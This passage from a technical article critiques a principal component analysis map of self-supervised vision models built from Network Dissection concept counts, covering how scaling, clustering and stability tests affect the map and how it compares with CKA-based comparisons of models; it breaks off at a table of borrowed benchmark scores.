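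One of the four category sizes is probably off by one. If the error is in the number of objects or parts, correcting it would change that category's entries by less than 2%. But if there were seven colours instead of eight, every colour entry would be 14% larger.

Since only detected concepts have a column, the divisors also depend on which models are in the study.

### PCA step by step

In *Principal component analysis*, Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) describe the method for any table with *n* rows and *p* columns. Here the rows are models and the columns are concepts.

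1. Subtract each column's average from its entries. This puts the average model at zero, and each entry now shows how far a model is above or below average for one concept.
2. Find the direction along which the models are most spread out. A direction is a list of *p* weights, **a**, whose squares add up to 1. The variance of the models along it is **a**′*S***a**, where *S* is the matrix of variances and covariances of the columns. The best direction satisfies *S***a** = *λ***a**, which makes it an eigenvector of *S*, and its eigenvalue *λ* is the variance along it.
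3. Find the direction with the most remaining variance among those at right angles to the first, then repeat for as many directions as needed.
4. Multiply each model's centred entries by the weights and add up the results. This gives the model's score on that component, which is its coordinate on the map.

The weights are called loadings. A concept with a large positive loading on the first component moves a model towards the positive end of the first axis, and one with a large negative loading moves it the other way. The overall sign of a component is arbitrary because **a** and −**a** describe the same line, so two programs can produce mirror images of the same map.

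The share of the variance that a component explains is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. Mustapha and colleagues kept three components, which explained 88% of the variance (87% in their appendix). Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% as a common, though subjective, cut-off for how many components to keep, so three would normally be considered enough. Fur and skin had the largest loadings on the first component, while the second gave more weight to objects.

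### A worked example with four models

Suppose four models have the following numbers of units for one object and one material:

| Model | "car" | "fur" |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 15 |
| Q | 30 | 15 |
| R | 20 | 10 |
| S | 20 | 20 |

The averages are 20 and 15. After centring, P is at (−10, 0), Q at (10, 0), R at (0, −5) and S at (0, 5).

The first component is the direction in which the squared scores have the largest sum. The variance is this sum divided by three, which doesn't affect the shares. The sum is 10² + 10² = 200 for cars alone and 5² + 5² = 50 for fur alone. An equal mix, with a loading of 0.71 on each, gives scores of −7.1, 7.1, −3.5 and 3.5, whose squares sum to 125. No mix has a larger sum than cars alone, because the two columns are uncorrelated. The first component is therefore cars, with 200 / 250 = 80% of the variance. P and Q are at opposite ends of this axis, and R and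 S are together in the middle.

We divide the car counts by 67 and the fur counts by 16, as in the LCE. P and Q are each 10 / 67 = 0.149 from the average for cars, and R and S are each 5 / 16 = 0.313 from the average for fur. The sums of squares are 0.0446 for cars and 0.1953 for fur. The first component is now fur, which accounts for 0.1953 / 0.2399 = 81% of the variance, and R and S are at opposite ends of the first axis.

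Each version of the map would look convincing on its own, with about four fifths of the variance on one axis. But readers would conclude from the first that the models differ mainly in objects, and from the second that they differ mainly in materials.

### What the division does to 144 columns

Mustapha and colleagues don't say why they divided the counts. Presumably they wanted to stop objects and parts from dominating the map just because there are so many of them. The division does prevent this, but it gives them too little weight.

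One extra unit for a colour moves a model 67 / 8, or about 8.4, times as far as one extra unit for an object. The effect on the variance is the square of this, so a colour column contributes about 70 times as much variance as an object column whose counts are equally spread out. There are fewer colour columns, but not 70 times fewer. If the counts in all columns were equally spread out, the categories would have these shares of the total variance:

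| Category | Distance moved per extra unit (object = 1) | Share with raw counts | Share after dividing by *t* | Share after dividing by √*t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1 | 46% | 7% | 25% |
| Parts | 1.2 | 37% | 8% | 25% |
| Materials | 4.2 | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| Colours | 8.4 | 6% | 57% | 25% |

To give the four categories equal shares, we would have to divide by the square root of the number of concepts. A category with *t* columns of variance *v* has a total variance of *tv*. Dividing its counts by *t* reduces this to *v* / *t*, which is smallest for the largest category, but dividing by √*t* reduces it to *v* for every category. (The first column of the table applies only to division by *t*.)

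The columns are not equally spread out in the real data. Colours have the largest multiplier but don't lead the first component, so the number of colour units probably varies little between models. Fur and skin might lead it because the models really differ most in these materials, or because the division makes differences in materials 4.2 times as large as the same differences in objects. Mustapha and colleagues released their data and code, so it would be easy to find out which explanation is right by repeating the PCA on the raw counts.

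### Why 88% is easy to reach

With 15 models and 144 concepts, a high share of explained variance is weak evidence that a few patterns account for most of the differences between the models.

One reason is the small number of models. Two points always lie on a line and three always lie on a plane, so 15 points span at most 14 dimensions, however many columns the matrix has. Three components out of 14 would explain 21% of the variance even if it were spread evenly. Chance makes the spread somewhat uneven, so columns of pure noise with equal variance would give about 30%.

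Columns with unequal variances have a larger effect. Suppose the counts for three common concepts have a standard deviation of 20 units, the counts for the other 141 have a standard deviation of 1, and no two concepts are correlated. The total variance is 3 × 400 + 141 = 1,341, and the three common concepts account for 1,200 of it. Three components would then explain nearly 90%, slightly more than in the LCE, although they would do little more than repeat three of the original columns. Similar figures are common in other fields. *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes*, which applies PCA to the genes of microbial communities, says it is not unusual for two components to capture over 95% of the variance.

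Parallel analysis compares the eigenvalues with those of random data, which can show how much of the 88% is more than chance would produce. *Achalasia alters physiological networks depending on sex*, a medical study, counted a component as meaningful if its eigenvalue was larger than the corresponding one from a random matrix of the same size. It kept four components for men and eighteen for women.

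That study used correlations, which put all columns on the same scale. For the LCE, shuffling the entries within each column would be better, because every concept would keep its variance but lose its relation to the others. If three components still explained about 88% after a thousand such shuffles, we could conclude only that a few columns have most of the variance.

In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) compared the class predictions of 151,407 models, most of them snapshots of networks at different points in training. Three dimensions captured 76% of what they call explained stress, which measures how well a map preserves the distances between models. This is more surprising than 88% of the variance for 15 models because, with so many models, the number of points hardly limits the number of dimensions.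 The two percentages aren't directly comparable, though, because explained stress is calculated from squared eigenvalues, which gives the largest dimensions more weight.

### When the first axis measures size

The total number of labelled units can dominate the first component even if concepts are only loosely related. If a model with more labelled units tends to have more of them for most concepts, the columns rise and fall together. For *p* columns with equal variance and a correlation of *r* between every pair, the first component's share is

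(1 + (*p* − 1)*r*) / *p*

With 144 columns and a correlation of just 0.3, the first component would have 30% of the variance and each of the others about 0.5%. At a correlation of 0.5, the first component's share would be 50%.

This happens often enough with physical measurements that statisticians talk about "size" and "shape" components. Jolliffe and Cadima give the example of nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth. All the loadings on the first component had the same sign, so it represented overall size, and it explained 78.8% of the variance. The second component, which explained 16.7%, separated teeth that were long for their height and width from teeth that were short for them. The two components together revealed a compact group thought to be a single species.

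For the LCE, the same check is to look at the signs of the loadings and correlate each model's score with its total unit count. Mustapha and colleagues report that the first component mainly follows the number of units for materials and, to a lesser degree, parts, so it isn't simply a count of all labelled units. It could still be partly a size axis, because the two SimCLR models have hardly any labels in any category, which would tend to make all the columns rise and fall together.

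### Other ways to scale the counts

Greenacre, Groenen and colleagues (2023), in *Principal component analysis*, call deciding whether to standardise the variables the first and most important step. In their example, a table of 149 countries with five indicators of well-being, life expectancy in years has a far larger numerical range than the other indicators and would dominate the result without standardisation. They add that standardisation is sometimes unnecessary when all variables are on the same scale. Unit counts are, so raw counts are a reasonable starting point.

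The alternatives differ in which models they place far apart. Here are the distances between three pairs from the worked example. P and Q differ only in cars, R and S differ only in fur, and Q and R have the same ratio of cars to fur but different totals. Distances are comparable only within a row.

| Scaling | P to Q | R to S | Q to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 20 | 10 | 11.2 |
| Divided by number of concepts | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
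| Divided by its square root | 2.44 | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| Standardised columns | 2.45 | 2.45 | 1.73 |
| Proportion of car units (percentage points) | 27 | 17 | 0 |
| Log-ratio of car to fur | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Bray–Curtis distance | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

**Standardised columns.** Dividing each centred column by its standard deviation gives every concept a variance of 1 and cancels any earlier division by 67 or 16. But it gives rare concepts far too much weight. If one model out of 15 has a single unit for "kettle" and the others have none, the column's standard deviation is 0.26. If the standard deviation for fur is 20, that one kettle unit moves the model as far as 77 extra fur units would. Since one unit can easily gain or lose its label, much of the map would be noise. Leaving out concepts that only one or two models detect would help.

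**Proportions.** We can remove differences in size by dividing each count by the model's total number of labelled units. Q and R then coincide, because two thirds of the labelled units in both are for cars. This shows what a model specialises in, but hides that Q has 1.5 times as many labelled units as R. Drawing each model's point with an area proportional to its number of labelled units would show this difference. Proportions are also unreliable for models with few labels. In a model with 10 labelled units, one more or less changes a proportion by about 10 percentage points, compared with 0.14 points in a model with 700. A few accidental labels could therefore put the SimCLR models at the edge of the map.

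To compute **log-ratios**, we take the logarithm of each count and subtract the average of the model's logarithms. This also removes size, and it treats an increase from 2 units to 4 like one from 20 to 40. But zeros have no logarithm, and a model that detects 90 of the 144 concepts has 54 zeros. The usual solution is to add a small number to every count, but the result depends on which number. If we add 0.5, going from 0 units to 1 changes the logarithm as much as going from 10 to 31, since both triple the adjusted count. Log-ratios are therefore better suited to the four category totals, which are rarely zero, than to single concepts.

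**Distances made for counts.** The Bray–Curtis distance, which ecologists use to compare the species at different sites, adds up the differences between two models' counts and divides by the total of all their counts:

Σ<sub>*c*</sub> |*D*(*m*, *c*) − *D*(*m*′, *c*)| / Σ<sub>*c*</sub> (*D*(*m*, *c*) + *D*(*m*′, *c*))

This distance is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for models with no detected concepts in common. Zeros cause no difficulty, and differences in size still affect it, as the distance between Q and R shows.

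PCA can't use such a distance, but multidimensional scaling can. It starts from a table of the distances between every pair of models. We square the distances, subtract the row and column averages, add the overall average and multiply by −½. The eigenvectors of the resulting table, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, are the coordinates. With ordinary straight-line distances, this gives the same map as PCA. Mulrooney and Brockmeier (2024) used a similar method in *Contrastive Learning to Fine-tune Feature Extraction Models for the Visual Cortex* to map copies of AlexNet that they had trained to predict activity in different brain regions.

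Multidimensional scaling has two disadvantages. It produces no loadings, so we have to correlate the concept counts with the coordinates to find out what the axes represent. Also, some sets of distances can't be reproduced exactly in Euclidean space, which leads to negative eigenvalues. The second dimension of Mao and colleagues' map had a negative eigenvalue, meaning that a gap along it reduces the distance between two models instead of increasing it. Some networks appeared more than 4 units from the point for perfect predictions, although their actual distance from it was below 0.2.

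Dividing by the square root of the number of concepts is probably the best replacement for the 2022 version, because it keeps differences in size, balances the categories and doesn't inflate rare concepts within a category. But no scaling is right for every purpose, and a grouping of models is more believable if it also appears with raw counts and with proportions.

### Adding a new model to an existing map

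If somebody trains a sixteenth model, they could simply repeat the PCA with it included. That takes almost no time, but it changes the axes, so all the other models move as well. To keep the map fixed, they should reuse everything from the original analysis:

1. Label the new model's units with the same images, vocabulary and thresholds.
2. Put the counts in the same 144 columns and use the same divisors. If the new model introduced two more colours and we updated the divisor from 8 to 10, every other model's colour entries would fall by a fifth.
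3. Subtract the original column averages, not new ones.
4. Multiply by the original loadings to get the coordinates.
5. Calculate how much of the new model's distance from the average lies outside the map. This is its squared distance over all 144 columns minus the sum of its squared coordinates.

The last step matters because PCA fits the axes to the original models. A new model with 60 units for a concept that the others hardly detect could land near the centre and look average. Units for concepts without a column don't appear at all, so their number is worth reporting.

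New models also tend to land too close to the centre, even when they resemble the old ones. Lee, Zou and Wright (2010), in *Convergence and prediction of principal component scores in high-dimensional settings*, showed that this happens when a table has many more columns than rows. PCA picks directions in which the original rows are spread out, but some of that spread is due to chance and doesn't carry over to new rows. In one of their simulations, with 100 rows and 5,000 columns, they estimated that new points were 0.47 times as far from the centre as they should be on the first axis and 0.33 times on the second.

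Their formula for this factor is

(*λ* − 1) / (*λ* + *γ* − 1)

where *γ* is the number of columns divided by the number of rows, and *λ* is the component's true variance if the noise in every other direction has a variance of 1. For 15 models and 144 concepts, *γ* is 9.6. A strong component with a *λ* of 50 would give a factor of 0.84, but one with a *λ* of 10 would give 0.48, so new models would appear only about half as far from the centre as comparable old ones. This is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes a large table with equal noise in all columns.

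In *Adjusting systematic bias in high dimensional principal component scores*, Jung (2017) studied data with few rows and very many columns, which is closer to the LCE. The scores of the original points are stretched by some factor, and those of new points shrink by the same factor. If the factor is 1.2, a model that belongs at 10 appears at 12 if it was used to fit the axes and at 8.3 if it was added later. Jung also found that scores on components consisting of noise are greatly inflated for the original points but not for new ones. If the third axis of the LCE is mostly noise, the 15 original models will be spread out along it, while nearly every new model will land close to zero.

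We can estimate the shrinkage by leaving out one of the original models, fitting the axes to the other 14, and projecting the left-out model onto them as if it were new. Repeating this for every model and comparing the resulting scores with the original ones gives a correction for each axis, similar to the one Jung proposes. We have to match the signs of the axes before comparing, since an axis can flip when we repeat the PCA.

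New models can also be added to maps based on distances. Mao and colleagues measure the new network's distance to every network already on the map and work out its position from these distances.

### Whether the untrained network should help to fit the axes

Mustapha and colleagues don't say whether the PCA included their network with random weights as a row. Including it could make a large difference, because a single unusual row can determine the first axis.

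Suppose 15 trained models have a standard deviation of 10 along some direction, and the untrained network is 50 away from their average. The trained models' squared distances from their average add up to 14 × 10² = 1,400. Including the untrained network adds 50² × 15 / 16 = 2,344, or 63% of the new total. The first axis would then mainly separate trained from untrained networks, a distinction we already know, and show less of how the trained models differ. Including all ten untrained networks from a proper baseline would add 15,000 instead.

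It is better to fit the axes to the trained models and add the untrained networks afterwards. Greenacre and colleagues do something similar with a variable, leaving a country's happiness score out of the PCA and then drawing it on the finished map as a "supplementary" variable. The untrained networks would still show where a profile falls without learning, much as Mao and colleagues' map marks a point called "ignorance" where a model gives every class the same probability. The part of their distance from the average that the map doesn't show should also be reported, since axes fitted to trained models may not capture what distinguishes an untrained one.

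The two SimCLR models raise the same problem, because their profiles are even smaller than the untrained network's. The case for including them is stronger because they are trained, but the axes should be fitted a second time without them. Greenacre and colleagues' measure of contribution can show whether this is necessary. A model's contribution to an axis is its squared score divided by the sum of all models' squared scores on that axis. The average contribution is 1 divided by the number of models, or about 7% for 15 models. If the two SimCLR models together contribute 60% to the first axis, that axis mostly reflects those two models.

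Closely related models can also distort the axes. Lee and colleagues report that in genetics, including members of the same family tends to create components that don't reflect the population as a whole, so researchers often fit the axes to one person per family and add the relatives later. The 14 self-supervised models come from ten methods, since MoCo, SimCLR, PCL and SeLa each appear in two versions. Fitting the axes to one version of each method would leave ten rows, too few for the main map, but would show whether counting some methods twice changes the axes.

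## Reading the axes and testing the clusters

The principal components give every model a position on unlabelled axes. To find out what each axis measures, Mustapha and colleagues correlated the models' coordinates with their category profiles, counted once in units and once in unique concepts, for a total of eight numbers per model.

### What the axes measure

The first axis rises strongly with the number of units for materials and less strongly with the number of units for parts. The second rises with the number of object units and falls with the number of colour units. The number of unique concepts matters little on either axis. Mustapha and colleagues expected this because most models detect similar numbers of unique concepts. The third axis, by contrast, mostly follows the number of unique materials.

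These correlations describe the axes but aren't independent evidence for them, because the coordinates are weighted sums of the counts. Weak correlations could also be due to chance. Eight numbers and three axes make 24 correlations. With 15 models, about one in twenty correlations between unrelated quantities is stronger than 0.51, so we should expect about one of the 24 to be that strong by chance.

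A low position on the second axis can mean few object units or many colour units. Under the LCE's scaling, one colour unit would cancel about eight object units if their loadings were equal and opposite. Two models could therefore be close together on this axis for very different reasons.

The third axis may mainly reflect two models, PCL-v1 and SeLa-v1, which have extreme values on it. Excluding SimCLR, they are also among the three models with the fewest unique concepts. Without them, the third axis might measure something else.

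### Three clusters

Mustapha and colleagues grouped the models with k-means, which divides them into *k* groups so as to minimise the inertia, the sum of the squared distances between each model and the centre of its group. They chose *k* = 3 with the elbow method, plotting the inertia for several values of *k* and picking the point where the curve bends.

| Cluster | First axis | Second axis | Members include |
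|---|---|---|---|
| A | low | low | SeLa-v2, SwAV, DeepCluster-v2, BYOL, supervised |
| B | high | low | InsDis, MoCo-v1, PIRL |
| C | low | high | MoCo-v2, PCL-v1, SeLa-v1 |

They point out that the models in A all learn by grouping images, whether by clusters, labels or altered copies, without negative examples. All the models in B and C except SeLa-v1 are contrastive methods that use negative examples.

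This pattern would be unlikely to arise by chance. Six of the 15 trained networks learn without negative examples. If A contains only the five models in the table, five networks chosen at random would all be among those six in 6 of 3,003 cases. But Mustapha and colleagues settled on this description after seeing the map, and another description might have fitted a different map equally well. BYOL, for example, is on their list of contrastive methods. SeLa-v2, SwAV and DeepCluster-v2 are also similar to one another, so they are weaker evidence than three unrelated methods would be.

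The choice of three clusters has little support. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, argues that the elbow method has no good theoretical justification and that reviewers should reject conclusions that depend on it. He also points out that k-means always returns exactly *k* clusters, which can look like success even when the data contain none. An elbow can appear without clusters too. If we place 15 models at equal distances along a line, the lowest possible inertia is:

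| Number of clusters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | 280 | 70 | 30 | 17 | 10 |

The curve falls steeply at first and is fairly flat after three clusters, so somebody could easily choose three, although the line has no single gap.

Mustapha and colleagues ran k-means on the profiles, not on the map's coordinates. They define a profile as the counts before division by category size, so the clusters and the map may come from differently scaled data. If so, it is mildly reassuring that the clusters still occupy different regions of the map. Running k-means on the counts both before and after the division would show which models change cluster.

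### Abstract and non-abstract detectors

Mustapha and colleagues explain the clusters by how abstract the models' detectors are. When many units share a label, they take it as a sign that the model has several simple detectors, such as for wheels and mirrors, instead of one abstract car detector. Models in C would then have many simple shape detectors, and models in B many simple pattern detectors, since materials such as fur are patterns. They assume that the unlabelled units of models in A represent abstract concepts that Dissect doesn't cover.

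You's finding that contrastive units tend to match parts of objects supports some of this. She also found that the contrastive network's representations were less sparse, with more of their numbers active for a typical image. We would expect both results if the network used several simple detectors in place of one abstract detector.

However, the supervised network on the map is a problem for this explanation, because it has more units per concept than BYOL and DeepCluster-v2. If many units per concept are a sign of non-abstract detectors, it should have many such detectors, yet it is in the cluster that supposedly has abstract ones. Its low position must depend on which concepts its units match, so it doesn't imply a low count. For instance, the network could have many colour units, or many units for concepts with small loadings.

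Nobody has measured the abstraction directly. One could collect photographs of cars from the front, the side and the inside, and record how each car unit responds. An abstract car unit should be active in all three views, while a wheel unit should respond mainly to the side view. If the explanation is right, the car units of models in C should respond to fewer views than those of models in A.

### What a low position can mean

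Even when a model really has few labelled units, abstraction is only one possible reason:

| Why the units have no label | What their most active images would have in common | Effect of a larger vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| They detect abstract concepts | An idea, but not an appearance | Labels some of them |
| They detect something concrete that the vocabulary lacks | An obvious feature, such as stripes | Labels most of them |
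| They represent concepts only together with other units | Usually nothing obvious | Labels few of them |
| They detect nothing in particular | Nothing | Labels no more than in an untrained network |

The third and fourth rows look alike in a profile, but searching for combinations of units that match a concept should help with the third but not the fourth.

A network with no labelled units would be below average for every concept. If materials and parts load positively on the first axis, this network must land at the low end of that axis on the map, even further out than the models in A. On the second axis, having no object units would move it down and having no colour units would move it up. The untrained network and the two SimCLR models have nearly empty profiles, so they should land close to this point.

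They may therefore be in the low corner next to BYOL and SwAV. SimCLR uses negative examples, so the description of the clusters would put it in B or C instead. It can't plausibly be in B, where models have many units for materials, but it could be in C if missing colours count for more than missing objects. C would then contain both models with many shape detectors and models with hardly any detectors. In both cases, someone who judges a new model's abilities by its position could mistake an untrained network for a good one. Marking the empty profile on the map would make this mistake less likely.

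SimCLR's unlabelled units probably detect something. *Towards Better Understanding of Self-Supervised Representations* searched SimCLR and other self-supervised models, without using class labels, for features that are highly active on particular groups of images. The features it found correspond to physical attributes of the images. This makes the fourth row of the table unlikely for SimCLR, but doesn't show which of the other rows applies.

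*Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* found that the self-supervised models it studied relied considerably on context, such as scenes and materials, and on combinations of concepts, even though ImageNet photographs usually centre on one object. For example, knowing whether an image contained a person made several pairs of feature clusters easier to tell apart. Dissect could miss some of this because it has no scene labels and gives each unit a single concept. A unit for "person in a kitchen" would at best count as a person detector.

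### New versions and single training runs

Three methods moved on the map between their first and second versions. SeLa went from C to A and MoCo from B to C, while PCL moved mostly along the third axis. Mustapha and colleagues conclude that some algorithms favour shape or pattern detectors and others balance the two.

Both versions of SeLa use the same basic algorithm but are in different clusters, which suggests that the rest of the training recipe matters at least as much as the algorithm. The second versions mainly added projection heads, more image alterations and longer training, all at once, so we can't tell which change moved a model. Oddly, similar changes moved three methods in three different directions. The effect may depend on the method, or some of the movement may be noise.

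Training MoCo with every combination of the three changes could separate these possibilities. There are eight combinations, so training three times with each would take 24 runs. If MoCo moved from B to C whenever the projection head was added, regardless of the other two changes, we would know that the head caused the move. But if runs with the same combination differed as much as MoCo-v1 and MoCo-v2 do now, the move would not be evidence that any of the changes had an effect.

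The map has only one trained network per method, so it can't show how far retraining would move a model. MIT CSAIL's list of dissected networks includes four repeat runs of an AlexNet trained on scenes. Comparing their full concept profiles would give a first estimate of this movement.

### Checking the stability of the map

Several checks can show whether the clusters depend on details that shouldn't matter. We list those that need the least compute first, because there is little point in retraining models if leaving one out changes the map.

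We can test the clusters by leaving out each model in turn and repeating the PCA and clustering with the other 14. To compare the new clusters with the original ones, we can look at pairs of models. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, and the two clusterings agree on a pair if both put the models together or both keep them apart. Say the original clusters have 5, 3 and 6 of the remaining models, and one model moves from the third cluster to the second. This changes 8 pairs, so the clusterings still agree on 83 of 91, or 91%. This percentage overstates how similar the clusterings are, because unrelated clusterings of these sizes would agree on 58% of pairs on average. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this by setting chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1, and is 0.79 in this example.

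Leaving out both versions of a method together is also worthwhile, because if only one is removed, the other can preserve an axis.

With more models, we could remove a larger share of them. *Resampling Method For Unsupervised Estimation Of Cluster Validity* proposes clustering many subsamples of the data and measuring how stable the result is. *Simultaneous Estimation of Number of Clusters and Feature Sparsity* (2019) describes several variants, including prediction strength, which clusters a training set and a test set separately, then checks whether the training clusters' centres would group the test points the same way. Fifteen models are too few for this, because splitting them in half would leave three clusters with only two or three models each.

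The next check is to resample the images and the concepts. We draw images at random with replacement until we have as many as in the original set. The IoU is a ratio of two sums over images, so if we save the pixel counts for each image, we only have to add them up again for each draw. This keeps each unit's activation cut fixed, which is a reasonable approximation for a large set of photographs. Each draw gives new labels, a new profile for every model and a new map.

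For the concepts, we draw columns with replacement within each category. This is a severe test for materials because there are only 16. Fur and skin have the largest loadings on the first axis. Fur would be missing from 36% of the draws, and both would be missing from 12%. If the first axis still follows materials in those draws, it reflects a general difference between the models. Otherwise, "fur and skin" would be a more accurate name for the axis than "materials".

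The next checks are repeat runs and different labelling settings. Training every method several times takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to start with models near the edge of a cluster. The distance between two runs of the same method can then be compared with the distance between two methods. Varying the labelling settings takes less compute, since each of the 72 combinations suggested earlier gives a map without any new training. K-means can also produce different groupings depending on where it starts. Running it from a hundred starting points and keeping the result with the lowest inertia removes most of this variation.

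These checks produce many maps whose coordinates we can't compare directly, because an axis can flip from one map to the next, and two axes can swap places or mix if they explain similar amounts of variance. We therefore rotate each new map to fit the original as closely as possible, which is called Procrustes alignment. Let *X* be the table of original coordinates and *Y* the table of new ones, with one row per model and each column centred on zero. We compute the singular value decomposition *Y*′*X* = *U*Σ*V*′ and multiply *Y* by *R* = *UV*′, which gives the best fit of any rotation, with axis flips allowed. The remaining distance between a model's two positions shows how much it really moved.

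Alignment always makes two maps look more alike, even unrelated ones. To see how much, we can shuffle the model names in the new map and align it again. We should also report the rotation. If the new map fits well only after a turn of 45 degrees, the distances between models are about the same, but the first axis is now a mixture of the old first and second axes. The clusters would be stable, but we could no longer read the axes as "materials" and "objects".

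We can summarise the checks by counting how often each pair of models ends up in the same cluster. For instance, SwAV and DeepCluster-v2 might be together in 98% of the maps, and SwAV and the supervised network in 55%. We would then trust the grouping of SwAV and DeepCluster-v2 in cluster A, but be much less sure that the supervised network belongs there.

Finally, stable clusters aren't necessarily real ones. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes a popular method of choosing the number of clusters, which is to pick the number that gives the most stable results. But if the models form one long cloud, k-means with two clusters will cut it across the middle nearly every time. We need to compare our clusters with those the same method finds in data that has no real clusters.

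One way to make such data is to shuffle each column of the matrix, as in the test of the explained variance. This removes the clusters, but it also removes any general tendency for some models to have more labelled units than others. The real profiles could then appear more clustered than the shuffled ones just because the models form a long cloud. A stricter comparison uses random points from a normal distribution with the same variance along each axis as the real map. These points keep the shape of the cloud but have gaps only by chance.

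We can score the clusters with the silhouette. For each model, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its cluster and *b* its average distance to the models in the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), which is close to 1 for a model well inside its cluster and negative for one that is closer to another cluster. We average it over all models, try two to six clusters, and keep the highest average. We then do the same for a thousand artificial maps to see how high this value gets without clusters. If more than 5% of them reach the real map's value, we have no good reason to believe in the three groups.

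### Maps built from activations

Another test, which Mustapha and colleagues suggest as future work, is to compare models without naming any units. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). It involves running two models on the same images, recording how similar each model's representations of every two images are, and comparing the two records. The result is 1 if the same images are similar in both models. Rotating a network's units doesn't change its CKA with other models, so a network like SimCLR isn't at a disadvantage if its concepts don't line up with single units.

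Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, used CKA to test whether models that are similar on one set of images are also similar on another. They calculated the CKA of every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets, then correlated the resulting lists of similarities for every pair of datasets. The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so the similarities between models mostly carry over, but far from perfectly. Correlations with the other datasets were lowest for aircraft photographs and medical images.

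The training objective had the clearest effect on this consistency. Self-supervised models had the most consistent relations to other models, and supervised models had the least consistent. In plots of the similarities, most self-supervised models also grouped together, as did models trained on images with text, but there were no obvious groups by architecture or size. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of the objective and the training data are hard to separate because the two overlap. For example, only image-text models were trained on the very largest datasets, and all the models trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, were supervised.

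These results are fairly reassuring for a map of self-supervised models that uses only scene photographs, as the 2022 map does. They are less so for the supervised network, whose neighbours might change with other images. But this is an inference from CKA, and concept profiles could be more or less sensitive to the choice of images.

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, avoided much of the overlap by using 35 models that had all learned from the standard ImageNet collection. They compared the models with seven similarity measures. For each measure, they calculated how much higher the similarity was within families of models than between them, relative to the typical spread. A family here means models with the same kind of architecture and training, such as self-supervised convolutional networks.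 Some of the scores are:

| Measure | What it allows when matching two models | Separation of families |
|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | No matching, compares distances between images | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | No matching, compares similarities between images | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | Pairing up units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes alignment | Rotation | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction | Any weighted sums of units | 2.09 |
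| All seven measures combined | | 12.42 |

Soft matching is the most relevant measure to Network Dissection because it pairs single units of one network with units of another. It separates the families better than Procrustes alignment, which can mix units by rotation. Individual units therefore contain information about how the network was trained, though the labels assigned to them could still be wrong.

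To combine the measures, Wu and colleagues turned each into a network linking similar models, then repeatedly updated each network with the links that the others supported. This procedure probably explains some of the jump to 12.42, because it makes the similarities among close neighbours more uniform and so reduces the spread. Still, the combined measure gave clear groups, whereas the individual measures gave fragmented and inconsistent clusters.

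In the combined result, self-supervised ResNets were closer to self-supervised transformers than to supervised ResNets. Wu and colleagues report that masked autoencoders, which are self-supervised models that learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, grouped with two families of supervised hybrid architectures. Their statement that all self-supervised models formed one cluster is therefore too strong. The self-supervised clusters changed when the researchers used the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while the supervised clusters stayed the same. This seems to conflict with Ciernik and colleagues' finding that self-supervised models are the most consistent, although that study looked at correlations rather than cluster membership.

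Wu and colleagues' groups differ from those on the 2022 map. In their results, SwAV and a version of MoCo, both self-supervised ResNet-50 models, grouped together and apart from the supervised ResNets. On the 2022 map, SwAV shares a cluster with the supervised network, and both versions of MoCo are elsewhere. Both results could be right. A map that includes transformers shows only coarse differences between ResNets, and SwAV might be the self-supervised ResNet closest to the supervised one. SwAV and the supervised network might also have similar numbers of units for each concept but represent images quite differently.

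A direct comparison would settle this without new training. The fifteen networks form 105 pairs. We could calculate the CKA of each pair on the scene photographs that Dissect used, and correlate it with the pair's distance on the 2022 map. Ciernik and colleagues found that 10,000 varied images are enough for an accurate CKA. The 105 pairs aren't independent, since each network appears in 14 of them, so we would have to test the correlation by repeatedly shuffling the network names on the 2022 map and recalculating it.

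Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, asked which properties models have in common rather than how to group them. They ran 162 models on 22,248 photographs of objects. For each model, they made a table of the similarity between every pair of photographs and broke it down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more, and might have high weights for animals or for red things. They then matched dimensions one to one between every pair of models and scored each dimension by how well it agreed with its matches in the other models. The scores are corrected for chance, so unrelated dimensions score near 0. The highest score was 0.54.

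They also ran stability tests on these scores that have not yet been run on the 2022 map. The ranking of the models by average score hardly changed when they resampled only 20% of the models (a rank correlation of 0.97). It changed somewhat more when they left out whole families (0.83) or used a different collection of photographs (0.81).

Among ten self-supervised ResNet-50 models, contrastive ones had somewhat more widely shared dimensions than the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction (*p* = 0.065). With only ten models, even a fairly large difference can miss significance. Mahner and colleagues also count SwAV and DeepCluster as contrastive, so the comparison doesn't test the division between methods with and without negative examples. In a different set of 23 ResNet-50 models, which had learned different tasks from the same images, the type of task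 did affect how widely dimensions were shared, and recognising objects and scenes led to the most widely shared ones.

Their most important result for concept profiles comes from asking people to interpret the dimensions. Raters looked at the 64 photographs with the highest weights on a dimension and said whether these had an object or idea in common, a visual appearance, both or neither. They chose "neither" for 4% of the most widely shared dimensions and 78% of the least shared. The less shared dimensions contributed about as much to a model's similarities between photographs as the others did. Dimensions aren't units, but if the same holds for units, the concepts Dissect can name are mostly those the models have in common, and a map of its labels leaves out much of what makes the models different.

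## Testing whether the map predicts performance on other tasks

A map that leaves out much of what makes models different could still help someone choose a model if those in some part of the map did better than the rest at some kind of task. Mustapha and colleagues looked for such patterns by correlating the models' coordinates with scores that Ericsson and colleagues published in 2020.

### The borrowed scores

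There are about 31 scores for each model:

| Task | Images | Test | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
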